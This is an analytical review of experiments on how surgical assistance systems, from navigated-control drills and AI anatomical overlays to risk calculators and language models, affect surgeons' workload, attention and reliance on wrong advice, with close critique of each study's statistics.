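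The experiment can't show how much of the extra mental workload came from automatic protection and how much from unreliable tracking, because every assisted operation combined the two. The assistant stopped the drill for technical reasons as well as at the border, and participants couldn't immediately tell which had happened. They had to look up from the microscope and read the navigation screen to find the cause.

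Manzey and colleagues mostly blame the tracking, based on what they saw during the operations. In a later experiment on training, they warned participants about false stops in advance. They are probably right about the frustration, but the case is less clear for attention. The gap in reaction times was widest in the second half of the operation, when participants had to work past the vein and expose the facial nerve. The drill stopped especially often there, and even with perfect tracking it would stop often so close to protected structures, so better cameras would probably remove only part of the burden. Manzey and colleagues suggest sounding an alarm or slowing the drill instead of stopping it. Researchers could separate the two causes by recording the reason for every stop, or by adding random stops to the unassisted operations.

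Lack of practice may also explain the 36 extra minutes. Participants had practised twice without the assistant but received only a short introduction to it before using it. In *Auswirkungen von Navigated-Control (NC) Systemen auf die Leistung, die Beanspruchung*, a German report on the same experiment, Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2011) expect such delays to last for at least the first 60 to 100 operations, based on earlier findings on pointer navigation. However, the researchers excluded people who took more than three hours. If false stops caused those people's delays, the average delay for a first-time user is longer than 36 minutes.

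Participants' physical measurements conflicted with their own ratings. Their heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure rose less with the assistant, though a measure based on the variability of the heartbeat showed no difference. Manzey and colleagues think that participants were calmer because the system kept them away from danger. This fits with the finding that blood pressure was already higher before the unassisted operations began, when participants knew they would have no protection. But frequent stops also gave them rests from drilling, which could have lowered their heart rate without making them feel safer.

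### One measure of situation awareness out of four

To measure situation awareness, the researchers interrupted each operation at the same step and asked participants to rank how close the drill had been to six structures, list the steps they had completed, estimate how long they still needed and answer three questions about the anatomy of that particular skull. Participants ranked the distances about equally well with and without the assistant (correlations with the true distances of 0.51 and 0.47). The researchers also found no significant difference in memory for completed steps or in estimates of the time remaining.

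Only the anatomy answers were worse with the assistant. The averages in the table amount to 14 correct answers out of 42 with the assistant and 23 out of 42 without it. Most of the gap came from questions about the vein and the membrane around the brain, both of which the participants had just had to expose. The vein was also the structure that the researchers had moved. Participants with the assistant may therefore have been less likely to notice the vein's unusual position, as one would expect if they had relied on the system to avoid it.

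The evidence for this is weak. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which can only detect a fall. If the assistant had no effect, four independent tests of this kind would have about a 19% chance of at least one significant result. In their German report, Luz and colleagues used a different test on the same answers and got only *p* < 0.10. False stops could also explain the difference, since people who keep looking up from the microscope see less of the bone. Manzey and colleagues add that the participants' inexperience may have contributed.

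### Experienced surgeons show much the same pattern

In *Impact of navigated-control assistance on performance, workload and situation awareness* (Luz, Manzey and colleagues, 2014), seven experienced surgeons did a simulated mastoidectomy with and without navigated control. They took 34 minutes with the assistant and 23 without it, an increase of 48%, compared with 56% for the novices. Both groups reported a higher workload with the assistant, though their bodies showed less strain. Even with the assistant, the surgeons took only about half as long as the novices did without it.

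The main difference was in quality. The experienced surgeons produced better results with the assistant, while the expert's ratings of the novices' work hardly changed. Perhaps surgeons who know how much bone to remove can rely on the stop as a safeguard and work closer to the border, whereas novices treat every stop as a sign that they are finished. That is a guess, and with seven surgeons the difference could be due to chance.

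Luz and colleagues list longer operations and higher workload as drawbacks for experienced surgeons, but not a loss of situation awareness. However, an experiment with seven people was most likely too small to detect a drop as large as the one in the novices' anatomy answers. Experience clearly makes surgeons faster, but it doesn't seem to spare them the extra time and effort of working with this system. Nobody yet knows whether it protects their awareness of the anatomy.

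### AI landmarks in gallbladder removal, judged on video

In most direct comparisons of AI displays for gallbladder removal, surgeons judge recordings, so these studies measure what surgeons think they see, not how they operate.

*Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* (Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues, 2023) tested four experts and four beginners, each of the beginners having done fewer than 50 gallbladder removals. They watched twenty 20-second clips that ended before the first cut near the ducts, when fat and a thin membrane still cover the ducts and a surgeon has to infer where they run. The participants drew the course of the main bile duct and the cystic duct, then watched the clip again with an AI's markings and could change their drawings. The study compared each surgeon's first and second drawings.

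Participants changed 43 of 160 drawings (27%) after seeing the display. Four outside surgeons judged that 30 of these changes were safer, 1 was more dangerous and 12 made no difference to the first cut. The 70% reported in the paper is the share of the 43 changes that were safer, not the share of all 160 drawings. Of all the drawings, 19% became safer and 73% did not change.

A change counted as "safer" if it moved the line for the main bile duct towards the gallbladder, since surgeons who believe the duct is close will cut further away from it. This doesn't measure accuracy, because a surgeon who moved the line too far would get the same credit as one who corrected a mistake. The quality of the AI's advice is also unclear. When Endo and colleagues tested the AI on other operations, they scored the overlap between its markings and a surgeon's from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The average was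 0.53 for the main bile duct and 0.21 for the cystic duct. They argue that this score is a poor guide to how useful markings are on moving video. They may be right, but the score gives little reason to assume that surgeons who followed the AI became more accurate.

Experience made little difference to how often surgeons changed their minds. Going by the percentages for each group, experts made 22 changes and beginners made 21. Of these, 17 of the experts' changes and 13 of the beginners' were safer. But no group watched the plain clip a second time, so the display may not have caused all 43 changes.

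### The Keio pilot

A more recent experiment at Keio University in Tokyo did score participants' answers for correctness. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, tested ten trainees in their fifth or sixth year after qualifying, who had each done between 34 and 110 gallbladder removals. Their AI coloured the surface of the gallbladder blue and an "alert zone" around the bile ducts green. After each ten-second clip, trainees answered a question about the last frame. Some questions were about how safe a point was for the first cut, and others were about the outline of the gallbladder.

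The researchers randomly divided the trainees into two groups. One group watched plain clips of five operations and then AI-marked clips of five others. The other group did the same with the two sets of operations swapped. No trainee saw the same operation twice, so none could improve by remembering a clip, and swapping the sets cancelled out differences in difficulty between them. But both groups watched the plain clips first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

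With the AI, correct answers about the first cut rose from 58% to 90%, and those about the outline from 70% to 92%. The paper's discussion section gives different figures, 64% and 62% without the AI and 90% and 88% with it. Whichever set is right, the gain is between 22 and 32 points. Each percentage is based on 50 answers.

That is a large gain, but the AI may have come close to giving trainees the answers. The researchers defined the alert zone, trained the AI to colour it and wrote questions to test whether the zone helped trainees choose where to cut. A trainee could have answered by checking whether the point was in the green area, without recognising any anatomy. The researchers give no score for the AI alone on the same questions. If that score were 90% for the first cut, trainees could have matched their assisted result by copying the AI every time.

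The cases were also fairly easy. Sonoda and colleagues excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, and eight of the ten patients in the test clips had gallstones without acute inflammation. They acknowledge that the system is unproven in harder cases and that clips lack the pressure of a live operation.

Another system, GoNoGoNet, marks where it is safe to dissect and where it isn't. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026), a review of such systems, describes a test on new operations in which GoNoGoNet found only 52% of the area that was safe to dissect. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, probably because most of each image was background, which is easy to classify. Researchers later ran it on recordings of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons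 in the injury group had used their instruments outside the safe zone more often, but some of the actions that caused injuries took place inside it. The surgeons had operated without the display, so we can't tell from the recordings whether seeing it would have changed what they did.

### Live operations

Cosma and colleagues searched five databases up to 15 August 2026 and examined 39 reports on building or testing AI to recognise anatomy or judge safety during gallbladder removal. Only six tested feasibility in the operating room, and one followed a system after hospitals had started using it. None randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to surgery with or without AI and compared clinical outcomes chosen in advance, and none showed that AI reduced bile duct injuries.

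The live studies mostly test whether the software works. In two of them, researchers displayed landmarks during 10 and 20 operations respectively. In another, an AI assessed in real time whether surgeons had achieved the critical view of safety in 40 planned operations. It agreed with the surgeon in 33 of the 34 operations where the surgeon reported achieving the view and in all six where the surgeon reported not achieving it. A study like this can't show whether the AI improves the surgeon's judgement, because it uses that judgement as the standard and counts any disagreement as an error by the AI.

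Two other studies came closer to measuring an effect on surgeons. After three hospitals introduced SurgSmart, a program that assesses the critical view on video, 15 of 18 surgeons improved their scores for achieving it. The study had no comparison group, so the surgeons may have improved with experience or because they knew someone was checking. In a randomised study of 18 surgeons from 10 hospitals, coaching with AI support improved surgeons' ratings for gallbladder removal and helped them achieve the critical view more often. This supports using AI in training, but doesn't show how surgeons perform with a display in front of them.

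Trials are lacking partly because bile duct injuries are rare. Endo and colleagues put the rate in Japan at about 0.4%. If a display halved this rate, a trial would need about 23,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more after accounting for similarities between operations by the same surgeon. A smaller trial could compare how often surgeons achieve the critical view with and without a display. Reviewers would score recordings that don't show the display, so they wouldn't know which operations used AI. This would at least measure how surgeons operate, although a better view doesn't guarantee fewer injuries.

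### When copying the assistant looks like skill

Suppose two trainees each judge 50 clips with an AI that is right on 48 of them. One copies the AI every time and gets 48 right. The other examines the anatomy, catches both of the AI's errors and makes two mistakes elsewhere, so also gets 48 right. Both average 96%, but on the two clips where the AI is wrong, the first trainee gets neither right and the second gets both. If the researchers had chosen only clips on which the AI was right, the trainee who copied it would have scored higher.

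An unbalanced set of clips can make this worse. Cosma and colleagues describe an AI that detects the main bile duct in operations using a fluorescent dye. It was right on 94% of 499 short clips, but the duct was visible in 468 of them, so answering "yes" every time would have scored almost the same. The AI correctly recognised only 6 of the 31 clips without the duct, so a surgeon who always agreed with it would have looked highly accurate on this set while being wrong on most of those 31 clips.

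Neither the Endo experiment nor the Keio pilot tested whether surgeons miss things that the display leaves unmarked. The published results also don't show why assisted trainees still made mistakes. In the Keio pilot, trainees with the AI got 5 of 50 questions about the first cut wrong. They may have followed misleading colours on those clips, in which case they should learn to trust the display less, or they may have ignored or misread correct colours and might do better to trust it more.

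## Does on-screen guidance make surgeons miss what it does not mark?

Older experiments with simpler displays tested this. Researchers put something unexpected in the surgeon's view, such as a loose screw, and asked afterwards whether the surgeon had seen it. They were looking for *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task. In the classic demonstration, people count the passes in a basketball video, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

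Medical training doesn't prevent this. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

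Inattentional blindness depends on where a surgeon's attention goes, so it can cause an omission error, such as missing an unmarked duct, even in a surgeon who doesn't trust the software.

### Why an overlay might cause it

An overlay draws computer-generated shapes on top of the surgeon's view, such as the outline of an artery that lies behind bone. Its developers hoped to save attention by putting guidance where the surgeon is already looking. With ordinary navigation, surgeons have to keep looking away from the patient to a monitor, and Léger, Drouin and colleagues note in *Quantifying attention shifts in augmented reality image-guided neurosurgery* (2017) that such shifts impair both thinking and movement.

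On-screen guidance could still make surgeons miss things. Bright shapes draw the eye away from the tissue around them, and solid ones cover the tissue underneath. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, a 2026 review, lists covered tissue, misaligned images and too much information among the hazards of overlays. Guidance may also narrow the task to steering towards an outline. Without guidance, a surgeon has to study the tissue to find the target, and may come across a screw while doing so.

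If solid shapes hide things, thinner lines should solve the problem. But if guidance narrows the task, surgeons will miss things even when the guidance is on a separate screen.

### The exposed nerve

Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer a camera to a target inside a cadaver's sinuses. At random, 17 saw a plain camera picture and 15 saw the same picture with outlines of the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The researchers didn't tell them that the cadaver also contained a screw and a critical complication, an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, where an instrument could injure it.

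None of the 15 participants with the overlay noticed the nerve, compared with 7 of the 17 without it. One participant with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 7 without it. If the overlay had made no difference, a gap as large as the one for the nerve would occur by chance in only about 8 of 1,000 such experiments. Participants with the overlay did navigate more accurately in the assigned task.

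The group with the plain picture did not do well either, with 10 of the 17 missing the nerve and five missing both the nerve and the screw. Participants also needed prompting that they would not get during an operation. The researchers asked four increasingly specific questions, from "Did you notice anything unusual?" to whether they had noticed a screw, and only 4 of the 32 reported noticing anything unusual.

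Because the overlay consisted of outlines, it probably covered little tissue. That makes hidden tissue an unlikely explanation for the misses.

A follow-up experiment in 2014 compared the overlay with navigation on a second monitor. Hults and colleagues report that 15 of 25 participants with the second monitor noticed the screw, compared with 8 of 25 with the overlay. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. But only one participant, who had the overlay, noticed the nerve. Hults and colleagues suggest that the nerve stood out less than in the first experiment. Guidance may also have distracted both groups, but the experiment had no group without guidance for comparison. The overlay no longer made participants more accurate, perhaps because both groups now had the same information.

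### Guidance on a separate screen has a cost too

In *Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in surgery*, Marcus, Pratt and colleagues (2015) included a group without guidance. They randomly assigned 50 medical students and junior doctors, none with experience of this kind of camera surgery, to five groups of ten. Everyone searched a model head for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, at the base of the brain. The unexpected object was a surgical clip.

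| Guidance | Noticed the clip |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Three scan views on a separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| Solid overlay, always on | 2 of 10 |
| Wire-mesh overlay, always on | 4 of 10 |
| Partly transparent overlay, on demand | 4 of 10 |

Across the four groups with guidance, 14 of 40 participants (35%) noticed the clip, compared with 90% of those without guidance. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance. Participants with guidance also finished sooner and moved their instrument a shorter distance.

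The separate screen did no better than two of the overlays, although it covered no tissue and put no bright shapes in the camera picture. A narrower task therefore explains the result more easily than hidden tissue or distracting shapes do. Speed may also have contributed, because someone who goes straight to the aneurysm may have the clip in view only briefly, or never. If the clip never came into view, missing it wasn't inattentional blindness. Researchers could check by measuring how long the clip appeared in each participant's picture.

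The differences between the overlays are much less certain. Only two fewer people noticed with the solid overlay than with either of the other two, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about six of ten such experiments. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to distinguish reliably between noticing rates of 20% and 40%.

### A video experiment in which the overlay made no difference

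Another experiment from 2015, which Hults and colleagues also review, found no clear effect of overlays. Researchers showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of robotic kidney surgery with a solid overlay, a wire overlay or no overlay, assigned at random. About half counted the movements of two instruments, while the rest only watched. The video showed a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle.

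Seven of the 24 people without an overlay noticed the swab, compared with 12 of the 49 with one. About 90% noticed the suture with or without the overlay. Counting made a much larger difference to whether people noticed the swab. Only 3 of the 39 people who counted noticed it, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched.

The researchers argued that mental workload explained the earlier results, because Dixon's participants had the extra work of keeping a tracked probe in view of the navigation camera. That is plausible, but the video experiment differed in another way, because its participants weren't trying to reach anything the overlay marked. The overlay could draw their eyes and cover tissue, but it couldn't narrow their task. The result therefore also fits the idea that overlays cause misses mainly when surgeons use them to find a target.

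The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its results are compatible with an overlay reducing the share of people who notice the swab by as much as 27 percentage points or increasing it by as much as 17. They do suggest that the effect is smaller than the 41-point gap Dixon and colleagues found for the nerve, at least among people watching a video.

### How much the experiments can show

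Hults and colleagues set strict conditions for a test of inattentional blindness. The object must be completely unexpected, people must be able to do their task without detecting it, and researchers must measure noticing directly. Three of the four overlay experiments used two objects. Someone who notices one object, such as a screw, may then look for other oddities, so the second object, such as a nerve, is no longer unexpected. Two objects also give people two chances to notice something.

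This probably doesn't explain Dixon's result. In the group with the plain picture, 12 people noticed at least one object and seven noticed each object, so only two noticed both. If noticing one object had no effect on noticing the other, about three people should have noticed both, so there is no sign that the first discovery led to the second. Both groups also faced the same two objects.

Hults and colleagues' criticism of how researchers determined whether participants had noticed something is harder to dismiss. Dixon and colleagues didn't specify which of their four questions was the main measure, and Marcus and colleagues didn't explain how they decided whether prompted participants had noticed the clip. People asked a vague question may report only what they thought was worth mentioning, while some people asked directly about a screw may say they saw one when they didn't.

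A surgeon may miss a nerve through inattentional blindness or while dividing attention between several things they knew might matter. The result for the patient is the same, but the remedy could differ. People who do well on tests of attention and memory tend to be better at dividing their attention, but a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little evidence that they notice unexpected objects more often. Hospitals may therefore be unable to prevent inattentional blindness by selecting attentive surgeons.

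Experience is not a dependable safeguard either. The overlay experiments had too few participants to compare experts with trainees. In a study of anaesthetists rather than surgeons, only 13 of 31 noticed the patient's head move in a video of an operation, compared with 38 of 46 medical students. The anaesthetists may have been better at ignoring what seemed irrelevant to their job.

These experiments yield little data, like other tests of a first failure. Still, two randomised experiments found large differences between people using guidance to reach a target and people working without it, so guidance probably makes surgeons miss more in that situation. There is much less evidence that an overlay is worse than the same guidance on a separate screen.

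### Perfect alignment did not make the overlay best

In *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019), 36 experienced surgeons each did one simulated gallbladder removal as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do three more with a perfectly aligned overlay, with guidance images beside the camera picture, or with no guidance. Perfect alignment is impossible in a real patient, so the study tested the overlay under ideal conditions.

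Both kinds of guidance led to fewer perforations and serious complications than no guidance, and the side-by-side images led to the fewest. Surgeons with the overlay took longer than the other two groups to dissect the area containing the cystic duct and its artery. They found the overlay more distracting than the side-by-side images.

The researchers didn't include anything unexpected, so the experiment can't show whether the overlay caused inattentional blindness. The results show that an overlay would still have drawbacks if misalignment were fixed. They also suggest that switching guidance off to keep surgeons from missing unexpected things could cause more injuries than it prevents.

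### AI overlays help surgeons notice what they mark

Recent experiments with AI overlays have mostly tested whether surgeons notice what the overlay marks, rather than something unexpected that it leaves unmarked. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five clips of keyhole bowel surgery with or without AI colouring. Two clips showed a real injury to the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder, one showed an injury to the pancreas, and two showed no injury.

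| | With AI colouring | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised ureter injury, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Recognised ureter injury, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| Recognised pancreas injury | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| Correctly reported no injury, ureter clip | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Correctly reported no injury, pancreas clip | 88.0% | 80.0% |

The gains for the ureter were statistically significant, but the gain for the pancreas was not. False alarms didn't rise significantly, which suggests that surgeons saw the ureter injuries better and weren't just more willing to report one. One of the researchers works for Anaut, which makes the software.

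The AI always coloured the organ that had been injured, and the surgeons knew that some clips contained injuries. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an unmarked organ is injured and nobody expects it. Among surgeons with an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery, the reported percentages imply that 19 of the 27 who saw the colouring recognised the pancreas injury, compared with 22 of the 26 who didn't. This faintly suggests that the colouring hindered them, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

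Research on bleeding also leaves open whether surgeons miss what the guidance does not mark. The preprint *AI Enhanced Surgeons’ Faster Responses To Intraoperative Bleeding In Laparoscopic Surgery* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 77 surgeons clicked on bleeding sites in 20 video clips. Those who saw AI boxes around the bleeding took 2.31 seconds on average and found 18 sites, compared with 3.13 seconds and 15 sites for the others. In separate testing, the AI detected 88% of bleeding clips, so in use it would leave some bleeding unmarked. Researchers could compare the two groups on clips where the AI missed the bleeding to see whether surgeons who are used to boxes react more slowly when none appears.

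Researchers could run a test closer to Dixon's by colouring the ureter in a clip where an instrument injures the bowel. They would give surgeons a task that requires following the ureter, say nothing about injuries, and compare them with surgeons who do the same task without the colouring.

Clinical trials also tend to measure what the guidance is meant to improve. The 2026 review of surgical oncology describes RIDERS, a randomised trial of AI-driven overlays in cancer surgery that enrolled 136 patients. The overlays reduced the share of patients with cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, next to nerves and vessels that the surgeons had preserved. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show whether surgeons overlooked anything elsewhere.

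The question is becoming more urgent as surgeons start using AI in operations on the kind of anatomy that Dixon's participants overlooked. According to Eyesmart's *World-First AI-Guided Brain Surgery Saves UK Patient's Sight* (2026), surgeons in London used real-time AI while removing a brain tumour pressing on a patient's optic pathways. A randomised trial in Toronto, *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, is recruiting 70 participants to test AI in gallbladder removal. If its researchers record the operations, reviewers could check whether surgeons using AI miss more unmarked hazards than those without it.

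### Wire outlines and overlays on demand

Wire outlines have some measured benefits over solid shapes. In the experiment by Marcus and colleagues, participants rated their depth perception better with wire mesh than with the solid overlay. With wire mesh, four of ten noticed the clip, compared with two of ten with the solid overlay. In the kidney video, 7 of 24 people noticed the swab with a wire overlay and 5 of 25 with a solid one. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Outlines also did not stop Dixon's participants from missing the nerve. They may be worth using for depth perception alone, but surgeons shouldn't rely on them to notice things they don't expect.

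An on-demand overlay lets the surgeon switch back to the plain picture. Marcus and colleagues found that four of ten participants noticed the clip with this design, the same as with a wire mesh that was always on. But the on-demand overlay was also partly transparent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being able to switch it off from the effect of how it was drawn. Testing the switch alone would require giving two groups the same drawing, always on for one and on demand for the other.

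Researchers would also need to record when each surgeon switched the overlay on. An on-demand overlay can help only if the surgeon looks at the plain picture while the hazard is in view, so a surgeon who leaves it on throughout does not benefit from the switch. Roethe, Rösler and colleagues (2021) collected this kind of data in real operations for *Augmented reality visualization in brain lesions*. They randomised operations on 55 brain lesions, 39 with an overlay in the microscope and 16 with conventional navigation, and recorded how long and in what mode surgeons used the overlay. Combining such records with a count of overlooked findings would give a much better test of whether the switch helps.

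### A second observer

Hults and colleagues suggest having someone with different expectations or goals review the same material. None of the four overlay experiments tested this, but the kidney video gives a rough idea of what a second observer might add. People who were counting noticed the swab 8% of the time, and people who were only watching noticed it 47% of the time. If a busy surgeon and a free observer noticed things independently at those rates, at least one would see the swab about 51% of the time. That would be a large improvement over the surgeon alone, but both would still miss it almost half the time.

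Telling the observer what to look for should help. In a study of brain scans that Hults and colleagues cite, radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. In an operation, though, nobody knows in advance what unexpected problem will arise. The surgeons in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues were told only to look for injuries in general, and without AI colouring they recognised the two ureter injuries 23% and 28% of the time.

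What the observer sees on screen may matter as much as the instructions. Ryu's results suggest that the overlay would help the observer spot injuries to marked organs, while Dixon's suggest that a plain picture is better for spotting everything else. A hospital could give the surgeon the overlay and the observer the plain picture, but researchers would first need to compare that arrangement with one in which both watch the same screen.

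## Do surgeons follow an assistant that is wrong?

A display can also mislead surgeons about things it does mark or measure. In a survey published in 2009, Manzey and colleagues asked 213 German surgeons who used navigation systems what they would do if the system contradicted them.

### What navigation users say they would do

Most surgeons said they would go by their own assessment, but 15 of the 213 (7%) would follow the system. After matching the scan to the patient before the operation, 42 (19.6%) did no further checks, and seven (3.2%) did none even before a critical step. These surgeons might never find out if a marker slipped during the operation. Ten surgeons (4.7%) doubted that they would quickly notice a malfunction.

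The survey probably understates how much surgeons rely on navigation. The question about conflict only applies to surgeons who have formed their own judgement and noticed that it differs from what the screen shows. A complacent surgeon who follows the crosshair without studying the anatomy doesn't notice a conflict, and can honestly answer that they would trust their own assessment. Surgeons' confidence about spotting malfunctions is similarly unreliable, because they only know about the ones they spotted. They also received the forms through their heads of department, which may have made them less willing to admit to skipping safety checks.

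The researchers sent five forms to each of 292 hospitals, and at most about 15% of the forms came back. Surgeons who skip checks may have been less willing to reply.

But the 7% is not a rate of overreliance either, because some of the 15 may be right to defer to the crosshair. Surgeons working in a narrow sinus see a flat camera picture with few clues to depth, so the crosshair may well be more accurate than their own guess. Manzey and colleagues treat the answers only as a first screening for problems.

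### Risk calculators change estimates more than decisions

Sacks and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, gave a national sample of surgeons four detailed cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. The surgeons estimated the risks and benefits of operating and not operating, then rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend an operation. Some surgeons, chosen at random, also saw figures from a risk calculator.

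The researchers asked surgeons separately about operative risk and about whether they would recommend an operation. Surgeons who saw the calculator's risk figures gave estimates closer to those figures, but they were no more or less likely to recommend an operation.

This is surprising because surgeons' views of risk do predict their decisions. In *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), which also used four cases, differences in perceived risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in decisions to operate. One possible explanation is that those perceptions include the danger of not operating, which was strongly linked to the decision but which a calculator of operative risk leaves out. A surgeon who expects the patient to die without surgery will operate whether the calculator gives a risk of 25% or 45%.

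Urologists responded similarly in *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*. Researchers gave 333 of them six cases of kidney, prostate or bladder tumours, and randomly assigned them to see the risks as a visual display, to see them as numbers, or to get no added risk information. The share who favoured surgery ranged from 19% to 69% depending on the case, but did not differ significantly between the three groups. With just over 100 urologists in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more in any one case, so it may have missed smaller effects. In some cases, the risk information did change which preparations the urologists chose, such as clearance by a heart or lung specialist.

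According to *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, a follow-up to a randomised experiment of this kind, the figures made surgeons' risk estimates more alike but didn't change their recommendations. "Gist" here means a rough sense that an operation is safe enough or too dangerous, which can easily stay the same when a risk estimate moves from 8% to 12%.

Neither experiment used deliberately wrong figures, so they measured influence, not overreliance. They still hint at where a faulty calculator might do harm. If accurate figures rarely change the decision to operate, moderately wrong ones probably won't either. A figure that is too low could more easily lead a surgeon to skip a heart check before the operation.

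### An analysis that left out the algorithm's mistakes

In *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment*, Brennan, Puri and colleagues (2018) used real cases with known outcomes, so they could tell good advice from bad. Their 20 participants were doctors in surgical intensive care units rather than operating surgeons. Each read eight to ten cases and estimated the risk of six complications. They then saw the algorithm's estimates, with the main factors behind each one, and could revise their own.

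The algorithm usually predicted complications better than the doctors did. The researchers scored both by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who had the complication received a higher risk estimate than one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The doctors' first estimates scored 0.47 to 0.69, depending on the complication, and the algorithm's scored 0.64 to 0.85. After seeing the algorithm's estimates, the doctors improved by only 2% to 5%, with no such gain for death within 30 days.

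Brennan and colleagues also report that most doctors adjusted their estimates in the right direction. But among patients who had a complication, they checked this only where the doctor had first put the risk lower than the algorithm did. Among patients who had none, they checked it only where the doctor had first put the risk higher. In all of these cases, moving towards the algorithm's estimate was the right adjustment, so a doctor who simply followed the algorithm would have appeared to use good judgment.

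To measure overreliance, researchers would need to examine cases where the algorithm was wrong. For example, when a patient developed kidney injury despite a low predicted risk, they could check whether doctors who had been worried became less worried after seeing the prediction. The change in AUC averages these cases with all the others. The doctors also gave both estimates in one session, and no group estimated twice without seeing the algorithm, so some of the gain may come from having a second look.

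### Cardiac surgeons rate language models

A language model can give advice as a fluent argument, which is harder to check than a number. In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* by Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), senior cardiac surgeons wrote 15 complex scenarios, each with an open question and a reference answer. Surgeons rated five language models' answers on ten dimensions, then saw the reference answers and could change their ratings.

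The review *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.57% of ratings changed from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% changed the other way. In the five most important dimensions, 10.16% became unfavourable. Leon and colleagues concluded that the main problem was surgeons accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning.

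The gap between 7.57% and 2.59% is weaker evidence than it looks that surgeons are more prone to accept bad answers than to reject good ones. Both figures are shares of all ratings, but only ratings that started out favourable could turn unfavourable, and vice versa. If three quarters of the first ratings were favourable, surgeons changed about 10% of each kind, which would show no difference between the two tendencies. The reference answers were also a kind of advice, and some surgeons may have changed a sound rating because an expert panel disagreed with it.

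The surgeons made no treatment decisions and didn't answer the questions themselves first, so the experiment tests whether surgeons can recognise a bad answer more than whether they would follow one. The models scored 0.92 out of 1 for understanding the scenario but only 0.51 for patient safety. When an answer shows a good grasp of the case, a surgeon has little reason to suspect that its plan is unsafe.

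### Wrong advice about knees and tumours

Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians judged 200 cases involving the anterior cruciate ligament of the knee, with and without AI. The AI was wrong on some cases, but the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without it to 96.4% with it. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors to automation bias.

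With the AI, errors fell from 12.8 to 3.6 per 100 cases. Automation bias accounted for about 1.6 of the remaining 3.6, so the AI prevented far more errors than it caused. The clinicians' accuracy also varied much less, with the standard deviation falling from 13.1 to 1.9 points. The AI may have taught the weaker clinicians to see what they had missed, or nearly everyone may have copied it.

AI advice was less clearly helpful to the pathology staff in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024). The 28 participants, none of them tested as surgeons, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI was a real system that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate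 as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a common genetic test requires.

Participants' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong, while 29 were from wrong to right. The AI therefore apparently did slightly more harm than good to the decision that depended on the estimate, though some of the 38 might have changed even without advice.

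The 38 wrong switches are about 7% of all assisted estimates. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%.

### Time pressure and experience

Participants in the pathology experiment had only ten seconds for half of the images.

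| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct estimates that wrong advice overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned estimates | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure made participants rely more on the AI but did not make wrong switches more common. The wrong switches made under time pressure did end up further from the truth, which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, errors varied so widely within each group of 19 estimates that chance alone could easily explain the difference. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some other experiments and reduced it in others. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the time pressure in surgery, where a surgeon may have to hurry because the patient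 is bleeding.

Experience seems to make people rely less on advice. In their later analysis of the same data, Rosbach and colleagues found that participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI, and so did those who were more confident when working alone. They also cite a study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis after a system contradicted it.

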